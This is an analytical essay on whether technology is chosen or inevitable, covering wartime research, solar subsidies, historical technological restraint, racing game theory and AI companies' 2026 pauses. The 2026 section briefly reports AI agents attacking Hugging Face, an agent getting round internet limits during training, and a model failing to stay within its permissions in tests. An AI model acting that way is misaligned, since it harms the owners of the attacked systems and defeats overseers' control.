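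Gross and Sampat compared how many patents each county produced in each field of technology. Before the war, the places and fields that later received the most wartime money had been following the same trend as the others. By 1970 they were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than those that had received none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the main radar laboratory was, inventors filed ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war. The original contractors don't account for the growth, and it didn't depend on later government funding. New companies and inventors moved in and attracted others.

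American research also shifted towards electronics and communications. In the fields with the most wartime funding, patenting grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France. Gross and Sampat compared fields within each country before comparing countries, so general war damage can't explain this difference, though damage specific to European electronics might. Engineers in several countries were working on radar by 1940, so the study is better evidence of how strongly America turned to electronics than of whether the world would have developed them otherwise. Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying the result today, when research is more global and many attempts to create regional technology centres have disappointed.

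No single government made solar power cheap. A megawatt-hour of solar electricity cost $300,000 in 1957, and the cost has since fallen by about 14% a year, to as little as $17 in sunny places (Hacker, *How solar energy became cheap*, a summary of Gregory Nemet's book of the same name). For decades the panels sold only in niche markets such as pocket calculators. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994, and installation costs there fell by more than 65% over the next decade (MacroPolo, 2021). The subsidy shrank on a published schedule and ended after ten years. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, considers this design especially innovative because manufacturers knew that there would be a market and that they would soon have to manage without the subsidy.

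Germany copied much of the design. Its feed-in tariff guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a price above the retail rate under long contracts, and the government raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004. Chinese companies expanded to meet the demand, then automated their factories and competed on price. In a lecture, Nemet (2019) described both Germany's market and China's cheap panels as gifts to the world, since buyers everywhere benefited from them.

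How much subsidies helped make solar power cheap depends on why its costs fell as production grew. If factories cut costs by gaining experience, German households that bought expensive, subsidized panels helped make later ones cheap. If the savings came from research elsewhere, the subsidies mostly paid for panels that would soon have cost less anyway. Economists still disagree about how much each contributed, but it is hard to explain such a large fall in costs without the several governments that were paying for demand at the time.

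The governments also had different motives. Germans, for example, were worried about nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, while Chinese manufacturers wanted to export. Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* argues that earlier support could have made solar power cheap much sooner, and Nemet told the magazine that solar took "way too long" to be a model for other technologies. Policy may therefore have shifted the arrival of cheap solar power by decades, but there is less evidence that it changed the technology itself, since most panels still use crystalline silicon, as the early ones did.

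### Could policy make AI assist workers?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist who helped develop the theory of directed technical change, believes governments can also influence whether AI assists workers or replaces them. He made the case in a UNESCO lecture, which Le Grand Continent published as *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024). The lecture draws on *Power and Progress*, his book with Simon Johnson.

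Acemoglu argues that a company's wish to hire depends on what one more worker would add, which can stay at zero even when output per worker rises sharply. He is disputing the view of many economists that workers benefit whenever technology makes companies more productive, because productive companies want to expand and hire. He illustrates his point with an old joke about a factory that employs a man to feed a dog and the dog to stop the man from touching the equipment. If the equipment becomes twice as productive, the owner has no reason to hire a second man.

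Henry Ford's factories also replaced workers with machines, but they created new work in maintenance, engineering and accounting, and employment in them boomed. In Acemoglu's account, wages then rose for most Americans as long as new tasks kept pace with automation and unions were strong, but from about 1980 new tasks fell behind. In work with Pascual Restrepo, he attributes 60 to 70% of the changes in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2016 to automation.

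This history is better evidence that societies can choose how to share the gains from a technology than that they can choose the technology itself. Acemoglu points out that wage inequality fell in Sweden during part of this period, although Swedish companies had access to the same machines. This suggests that stronger bargaining or different institutions can limit inequality, but it doesn't show whether Sweden could have made companies invent different machines. The estimate for the United States is also hard to interpret, because the groups of workers who lost the most tasks to machines often also lost union protection and faced more foreign competition.

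Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers at first, because its abilities are limited. They expect replacement to win later because a tool still needs a person to use it. Take their example of cleaning rooms. Let w be a cleaner's hourly wage, m the number of rooms that the cleaner can do in an hour with good tools, and r the cost of having a robot clean a room. If we ignore the cost of the tools, the robot is cheaper when

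r < w/m

A cleaner who earns $20 an hour and cleans four rooms an hour costs $5 a room, so a robot has to cost less than that to replace the cleaner. Tools that double the cleaner's speed lower the threshold to $2.50. If the cost of robots falls by 30% a year, those tools delay replacement by about two years, as would a tax that doubled the price of a robot. The cleaner would keep the job permanently only if the tools kept improving as fast as the robots or customers preferred a human cleaner.

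Directed technical change offers some hope of this, since a tax on AI that replaces workers would also encourage companies to develop tools for workers. But the comparison with cars is weak in one respect. Electric motors and petrol engines are different enough that knowledge about one adds little to knowledge about the other, whereas the AI model that helps a programmer is often the same one that could do the programmer's job. In the earlier example, if research on either technology raised knowledge of both equally, a temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect.

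Companies' use of AI gives some support to Barnett and colleagues. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of businesses' use of its models through its programming interface involved handing over tasks, compared with about half of the use in its own app. But a company can hand over many tasks and keep the employee, as Ford did. Policy could therefore probably change how quickly AI replaces workers and how well they live in the meantime, but the case that it could permanently limit AI to assisting workers is much weaker.

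### Technologies that people gave up

Giving up a technology is harder for a government than redirecting it, because the government may have no alternative to offer. Matthijs Maas has been compiling a list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, chose not to build it, or abandoned it after development, though many still need investigation. He distinguishes decisions that one party made alone from those that several coordinated and those that outsiders imposed. He also rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how far it might apply to advanced AI, and acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

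*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas's essay introducing the survey, notes that the physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. In England, investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

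The number 160 is a poor guide to how often restraint succeeds. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it, not because anyone decided against it. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries seem a likelier main cause. The list also leaves out failed attempts to stop a technology, so it can't give a success rate. But it may miss many real cases of restraint too, because a weapon rejected by a committee leaves little trace.

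Four better-known cases show what makes restraint easier or harder.

| Technology | Advantage given up | Substitutes | Could others detect a breach? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, against a rival without them | An ally's protection | Usually | Most programmes ended, but nine states have weapons |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for most armies | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | The United States stopped, and the Soviet Union secretly continued |
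| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatments | Not easily | No confirmed birth |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Only weaker encryption | Hardly at all | Delay |

**Nuclear weapons.** States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, according to the Verfassungsblog essay, and abandoned most of them. Only ten states have built the weapons, including South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs around 1990. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

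Many of the countries that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons had American protection, which gave them some of the benefit of a bomb without having one, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Reactors and enrichment plants are also hard to hide, although inspectors missed much of Iraq's programme before 1991. Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main example of a technology too powerful to restrain. They are right about the first states to get the bomb, since none of the five that had tested one by 1964 has given up its weapons. But they are wrong if they mean that most states able to build a bomb will build one.

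The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The United States gave up rather little, because it already had a nuclear arsenal and germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992.

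The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme before emigrating, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet Union broke the treaty even though the military advantage was doubtful, which suggests that the chance of detecting cheating can matter as much as the temptation to cheat.

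Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys about two decades later. Many countries have banned cloning babies, though the United States has no federal law against it. Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning offers no quick advantage, and this seems right. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than twenty years for them to grow up, and most people who want a child have other ways of having one.

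The restraint on human cloning is also less of an achievement than it looks. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have been dangerous for mother and child. A determined scientist could probably break the rules. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a similar international consensus against it, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Others could have secretly cloned a baby, and the most likely reason nobody is known to have done so is that few people want it enough. In any case, thirty years is too short to tell whether people have given up human cloning or only delayed it.

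**Encryption.** In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority obtain the key. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They also say that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case it closed its investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, without charging him.

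The Clipper chip failed quickly because hardly anyone bought it. The export rules lasted longer. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally sell foreigners only encryption with 40-bit keys, which allow 2^40, or about a trillion, possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher found one key in eight days by trying possibilities on a network of computers. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, and the same search would have taken 2^88 times as long. Many foreign users had weak protection until the government relaxed the rules in 2000. But banks and shops needed strong encryption to do business online, and officials had no practical way to see who was copying a program.

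### Does restraint fail when the advantage is overwhelming?

Barnett and colleagues claim that nobody can forgo a quick, overwhelming advantage, citing nuclear weapons and encryption among other cases. They also mention Catholic rulers who tried to control the printing press and Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded.

Except for nuclear weapons, most of these cases involve a government trying to keep a technology from other people while using or allowing it at home. Such attempts may fail for reasons that wouldn't apply if everyone able to build the technology agreed to stop. Four failures are also weak evidence for a law of history. If restraint succeeded half the time, four cases in a row would still fail one time in 16, and people who choose examples to support an argument can easily find four failures.

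The larger difficulty is judging the advantage without being influenced by the outcome. *The Road Not Taken*, a paper on how people evaluate inventions, argues that once we know a technical path succeeded, we struggle to see why anyone might have preferred another. Hindsight can also distort how we see a technology that people gave up. Maas observes that later writers often assume it was never viable, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance.

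The Soviet Union gave up a technology in 1970, when its leaders declined to fund the full OGAS computer network, partly because ministries were fighting over who would control it. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the country a tremendous advantage, with computers running whole industries within a decade. Even if OGAS would never have worked, Soviet leaders gave up what at least one worried rival had seen as an overwhelming advantage, and concern about risk played no part in their decision.

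Japan's Tokugawa rulers long restricted guns and gunsmiths but never eliminated guns, so the Verfassungsblog essay overstates the case when it lists a 250-year ban. Still, Japan made little effort to improve a weapon that had decided battles there. The country was at peace under one government and had little contact with foreign armies. When American warships arrived in 1853, it began to rearm quickly. Guns gave no overwhelming advantage in a country without military rivals, so the advantage that Barnett and colleagues describe depends partly on the political situation, and the prospects for restraint could change with it.

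A fairer test would start with estimates of what people gave up. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for three cases in which concern about harm to others outweighed a large incentive.

| Technology | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
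| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 |

Nuclear power fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, since the loss was modest and countries could burn coal or gas instead. Geoengineering also fits, because it would help many countries at once and only after decades, so no country would gain a quick lead over its rivals. The vaccine trials fit less well. By this estimate the benefit was enormous and quick, and a country that had a vaccine some months earlier could have reopened its economy before others. But most of the gain would have gone to the public, while the companies and ethics boards that made the decision would have been blamed if a volunteer died.

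None of these cases shows a group of rivals giving up a technology for long, without a substitute, when each believed the technology would quickly put it ahead of the others. This suggests such restraint would be difficult, but there have been too few clear tests to call it impossible.

Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Teller's giant bomb would have needed years of work with nothing useful to sell along the way, whereas AI companies earn money from each model. Governments could often end a weapons programme by closing a single institution, but many companies and countries now build AI. Detection is more promising during training, because the largest models need huge data centres, which are about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant. But once someone publishes a model's weights, stopping people from copying them is as hard as it was with PGP.

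## How far does competition bind AI companies and states?

A company or country that gives up a useful technology may fall behind others that keep it. In 2015 Allan Dafoe built a theory of technological determinism on this pressure and called it military–economic adaptationism. In this theory, people may accept or refuse a technology for any reason, including religion, taste or fear. But if it makes armies stronger or economies more productive, those who refuse it tend to lose territory, customers or influence to those who accept it. Others see this and adopt the technology to avoid the same losses. The theory therefore doesn't require technology to have a logic of its own.

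Suppose that half of the world economy belongs to countries that adopt a technology and grow by 3% a year, and the other half to countries that refuse it and grow by 1%. Even if no country ever switches, the adopters will have 55% of the world economy after ten years, 73% after fifty and 98% after two hundred. A historian who studied one country for a decade might find people freely rejecting the technology and suffering little harm, while one who compared continents over two centuries would find the technology almost everywhere.

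Dafoe uses this difference in scale to reconcile determinism with the many case studies in which particular groups decided what a technology became. Both can be right, because competition leaves groups free to make individual decisions but limits which ones last. Where there is little competition, as in Tokugawa Japan, a society can neglect even a powerful weapon for a long time.

How long countries can refuse full automation depends on how much faster it makes adopters grow. If adopters and refusers started with equal shares of the economy, and adopters grew by 30% a year while refusers grew by 3%, adopters would have 91% of the economy after ten years. Barnett and colleagues' claim that nobody can forgo full automation depends on an advantage of roughly this size. But refusers would still have 44% after one year, so countries could delay briefly even under strong competition, unless a small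 lead quickly became decisive.

### Do states adopt technology faster under pressure?

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* examines why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. New technologies usually hurt the owners of old ones, who lobby governments to block them. Milner and Solstad argue from two centuries of data that governments resist this lobbying when they fear other countries. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or go under.

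In their model, a government chooses a level of support for a new technology, s, between 0 and 1. Established firms offer the government money or votes to keep s low, and consumers do the same to raise it. The country may then get into a dispute with another, and better technology improves its chance of winning. The government chooses the s that maximises

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

V is the expected payoff from disputes, g_f is the firms' benefit from the technology, and g_c is the consumers' benefit. As s rises, g_f falls and g_c grows. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all value national defence. τ measures how competitive the international system is, and equals p/γ, where p is the probability of a dispute and γ is how widely countries differ in strength. A little extra technology can decide a dispute between evenly matched countries, but when countries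 are very unequal the weaker side usually backs down anyway. The government therefore chooses a higher s when τ is higher.

Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated among countries. Their data included more than 90,000 yearly observations of how fast nearly 160 countries adopted 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors. They measured concentration with an index that rises with the sum of the squares of countries' shares of power. That sum is 0.2 if five countries each have 20% of the world's power, and 0.4 if one has 60% and the other four have 10% each. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, and governments' efforts to promote technology were related to their worries about foreign competition.

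The 90,000 observations make this evidence look stronger than it is, because they share fewer than 200 values of the main variable. The world has only one distribution of power in any year, and it changes slowly. A third factor could have altered the balance of power first and adoption later. The study also covers only how fast countries adopted existing technologies, most of them foreign. It is good evidence that rivalry weakens resistance to a technology, but it provides little evidence about whether rivalry determines what people invent.

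The results don't imply that the United States and China must race to build AI. Milner and Solstad suggest that when a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep a technology from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Two states far ahead of all others in AI could reach a similar agreement if both wanted one.

### When is racing the best choice?

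Whether competition removes a choice depends on what each side would gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or to pace, which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The table shows how much each choice is worth to a company, where higher numbers are better.

| Choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone brings a great prize | 4 | 1 |
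| Race, if racing alone is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone brings a large prize, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a company certain that its rival will pace still does better by racing.

If racing alone is dangerous, pacing is the best reply to a rival that paces and racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so either outcome can last. Let q be the probability that the rival will pace. Pacing is then worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A company should pace if q is more than one half. If racing alone pays some other amount, T, below 3, it should pace when

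q > 1/(4 − T)

A company needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate before it prefers to cooperate itself if T is 2.5, and if T is 3 it would be indifferent between cooperating and not even if it were certain.

Trust is harder with more companies. Suppose there are five, and a single racer would spoil pacing for the rest. With T at 2, each company has to believe it more likely than not that all four others will pace. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to pace, it has to be about 84% sure of each.

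Companies can avoid racing even in a prisoner's dilemma. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can pace until the other races, and then race in every later round. A company that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Pacing is worth continuing if a company values a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as the same payoff now. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and one round of racing does not settle the contest. A government could also fine companies that race, and any fine above 1 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did.

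In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reasons to think that racing alone is dangerous. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other people would bear most of that damage, while the company that raced would keep the revenue from being first. Racing alone may therefore give a company a payoff of 4 even if it is a disaster for society. Laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause reduce this gap between the company's payoff and society's, and Amodei opposes weakening them.

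Anthropic has also tried to reduce the disadvantage of pacing alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Other companies then take more interest in those practices. If better recruits and more loyal customers made pacing alone worth more than 1, a company would do better to pace even while its rival raced. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits a tension in it, because it works best for the leading company, and being ahead speeds up the whole field.

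### What stopped in 2026

In February, Anthropic revised its policy on developing dangerous models, making it easier to continue. It dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the game's terms, it refused to pace alone if that meant falling behind.

Yet Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei later wrote that this probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By June the company had also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The post dismisses the pledge because one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to keep it. That objection is fair if a company would gain a lot by racing while the others slowed down. If doing so would be dangerous, a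 conditional pledge makes sense, but companies can rely on it only if they can check each other's behaviour.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and began to release GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. On 20 September an agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in tests.

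In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

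The clearest case of a company slowing down without an accident came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

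UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
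| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced in August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From September, with no fixed end | An agent got round internet limits |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | The model's behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |
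| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until it can detect misuse better | Concern about misuse |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 14 days after training | An experiment in slowing AI's improvement of AI |

A company that stops a release gives up revenue but can still use the model for its own research. Only the pauses in training and the 14-day rule directly restrict how a company builds its next model.

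Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. But it accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The evaluators may eventually provide better evidence. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies haven't given them the same full access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property.

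### Did the pauses slow AI down?

Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed its training. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have been developing them before anyone knew about the delay, so the releases aren't evidence that it exploited the delay. Still, customers who wanted a new model that autumn had several to choose from. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while its pretraining was on hold.

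Weeks before Amodei's November essay, METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. A comparison with the previous year can't detect a pause of a few weeks. The November delay will affect only models Anthropic has yet to train, so measurements of current models can't show what the delay achieved.

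The only estimates so far come from modelling. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, compared the delay under the 14-day rule with the delay under a law that Amodei proposes, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop others. The estimates are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
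|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days after each improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same modelling, the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period, by contrast, delays the use of better AI to make better AI, and it applies to each new model. Even so, the estimated delay is only about the length of one waiting period for the first milestone and up to about two for the second.

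These figures depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The figures are still useful for comparing policies. Waiting periods may have a far larger effect than the training delay, which attracted more attention.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This can be true even if Lifland's estimate is right. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted about seven weeks, so a company that delayed by six weeks could lose first place while giving everyone else only a few more days to prepare.

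### Did the companies choose freely?

On one reading, these events show that the companies had a choice and used it. Anthropic delayed training without an incident to prompt it and moved staff away from improving capabilities, and OpenAI withheld a finished model. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation changes what is profitable.

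On the other reading, the companies chose only short delays, and mostly after something had gone wrong. Each of OpenAI's stoppages followed security failures or worrying tests. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also went ahead with their flagship releases in November, two months after their leaders had praised a slower pace.

The second reading is more accurate about how much the companies gave up, but wrong that incidents forced every delay. No incident triggered Anthropic's training delay, and the company withheld Mythos for four months. The pattern fits a market in which a company can give up part of its lead to be cautious but won't fall far behind.

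Competition may not be the only reason the delays were short. Amodei has written that a pause would be infeasible, and also undesirable because AI has great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely. A company that doesn't want to stop will carry on even if its rivals would stop. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would suggest whether he continues because of competition or because he prefers to.

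Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise doesn't show how costly the delay was, because index funds had to buy the shares that day when MSCI added the company to its widely used share indexes. Slowing down could even help the largest companies financially. In UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its article, Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each new model costs more than the last, so spending less on the race would give investors a clearer path to profit. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, rejects the call to slow down.

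Companies also compete for staff, which can favour caution. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. If racing drove enough of them to leave, a company could lose the people it needs to win.

### What governments could change

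An agreement among AI companies to slow development may be illegal, because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether companies could lawfully slow down together. So even companies that trusted one another might need a government's permission to do so.

A law would also remove the need for trust. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and to let officials block the training or release of unacceptably dangerous models. OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as companies prove their safeguards work. They suggested tracking models' progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But companies calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged,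 so regulators couldn't yet use it to enforce the same limit on everyone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The danger is real because an evaluator or an audit costs a small company proportionally more. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but has left a regulator to decide which companies those are.

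The American government has done little to restrict the companies so far. On 29 September they signed a White House accord that supports internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Ya Libnan observes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Huamani and Chan say the White House does not want to lose its advantage over China.

If the United States slowed down alone, its lead would limit how much time it could gain. If it were nine months ahead and halved its rate of progress while China continued as before, China would catch up after 18 months, and the frontier would then be nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the United States stopped completely, China would catch up after nine months, and the delay would be the same. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, yet hoped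 in September to gain an extra year or two.

Two things could close this gap without an agreement. The United States could slow China as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against theft and copying of models. China might also slow down on its own if American companies produced fewer advances to learn from. thezvi thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, partly because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier.

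Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

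This strategy makes sense if both governments think winning alone would be dangerous. An American pause would give the other government an opportunity rather than a reason to stop if that government thinks winning alone would bring a great prize. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The talks and the channel could help each side learn how the other sees the danger, but they don't limit how fast either develops AI.
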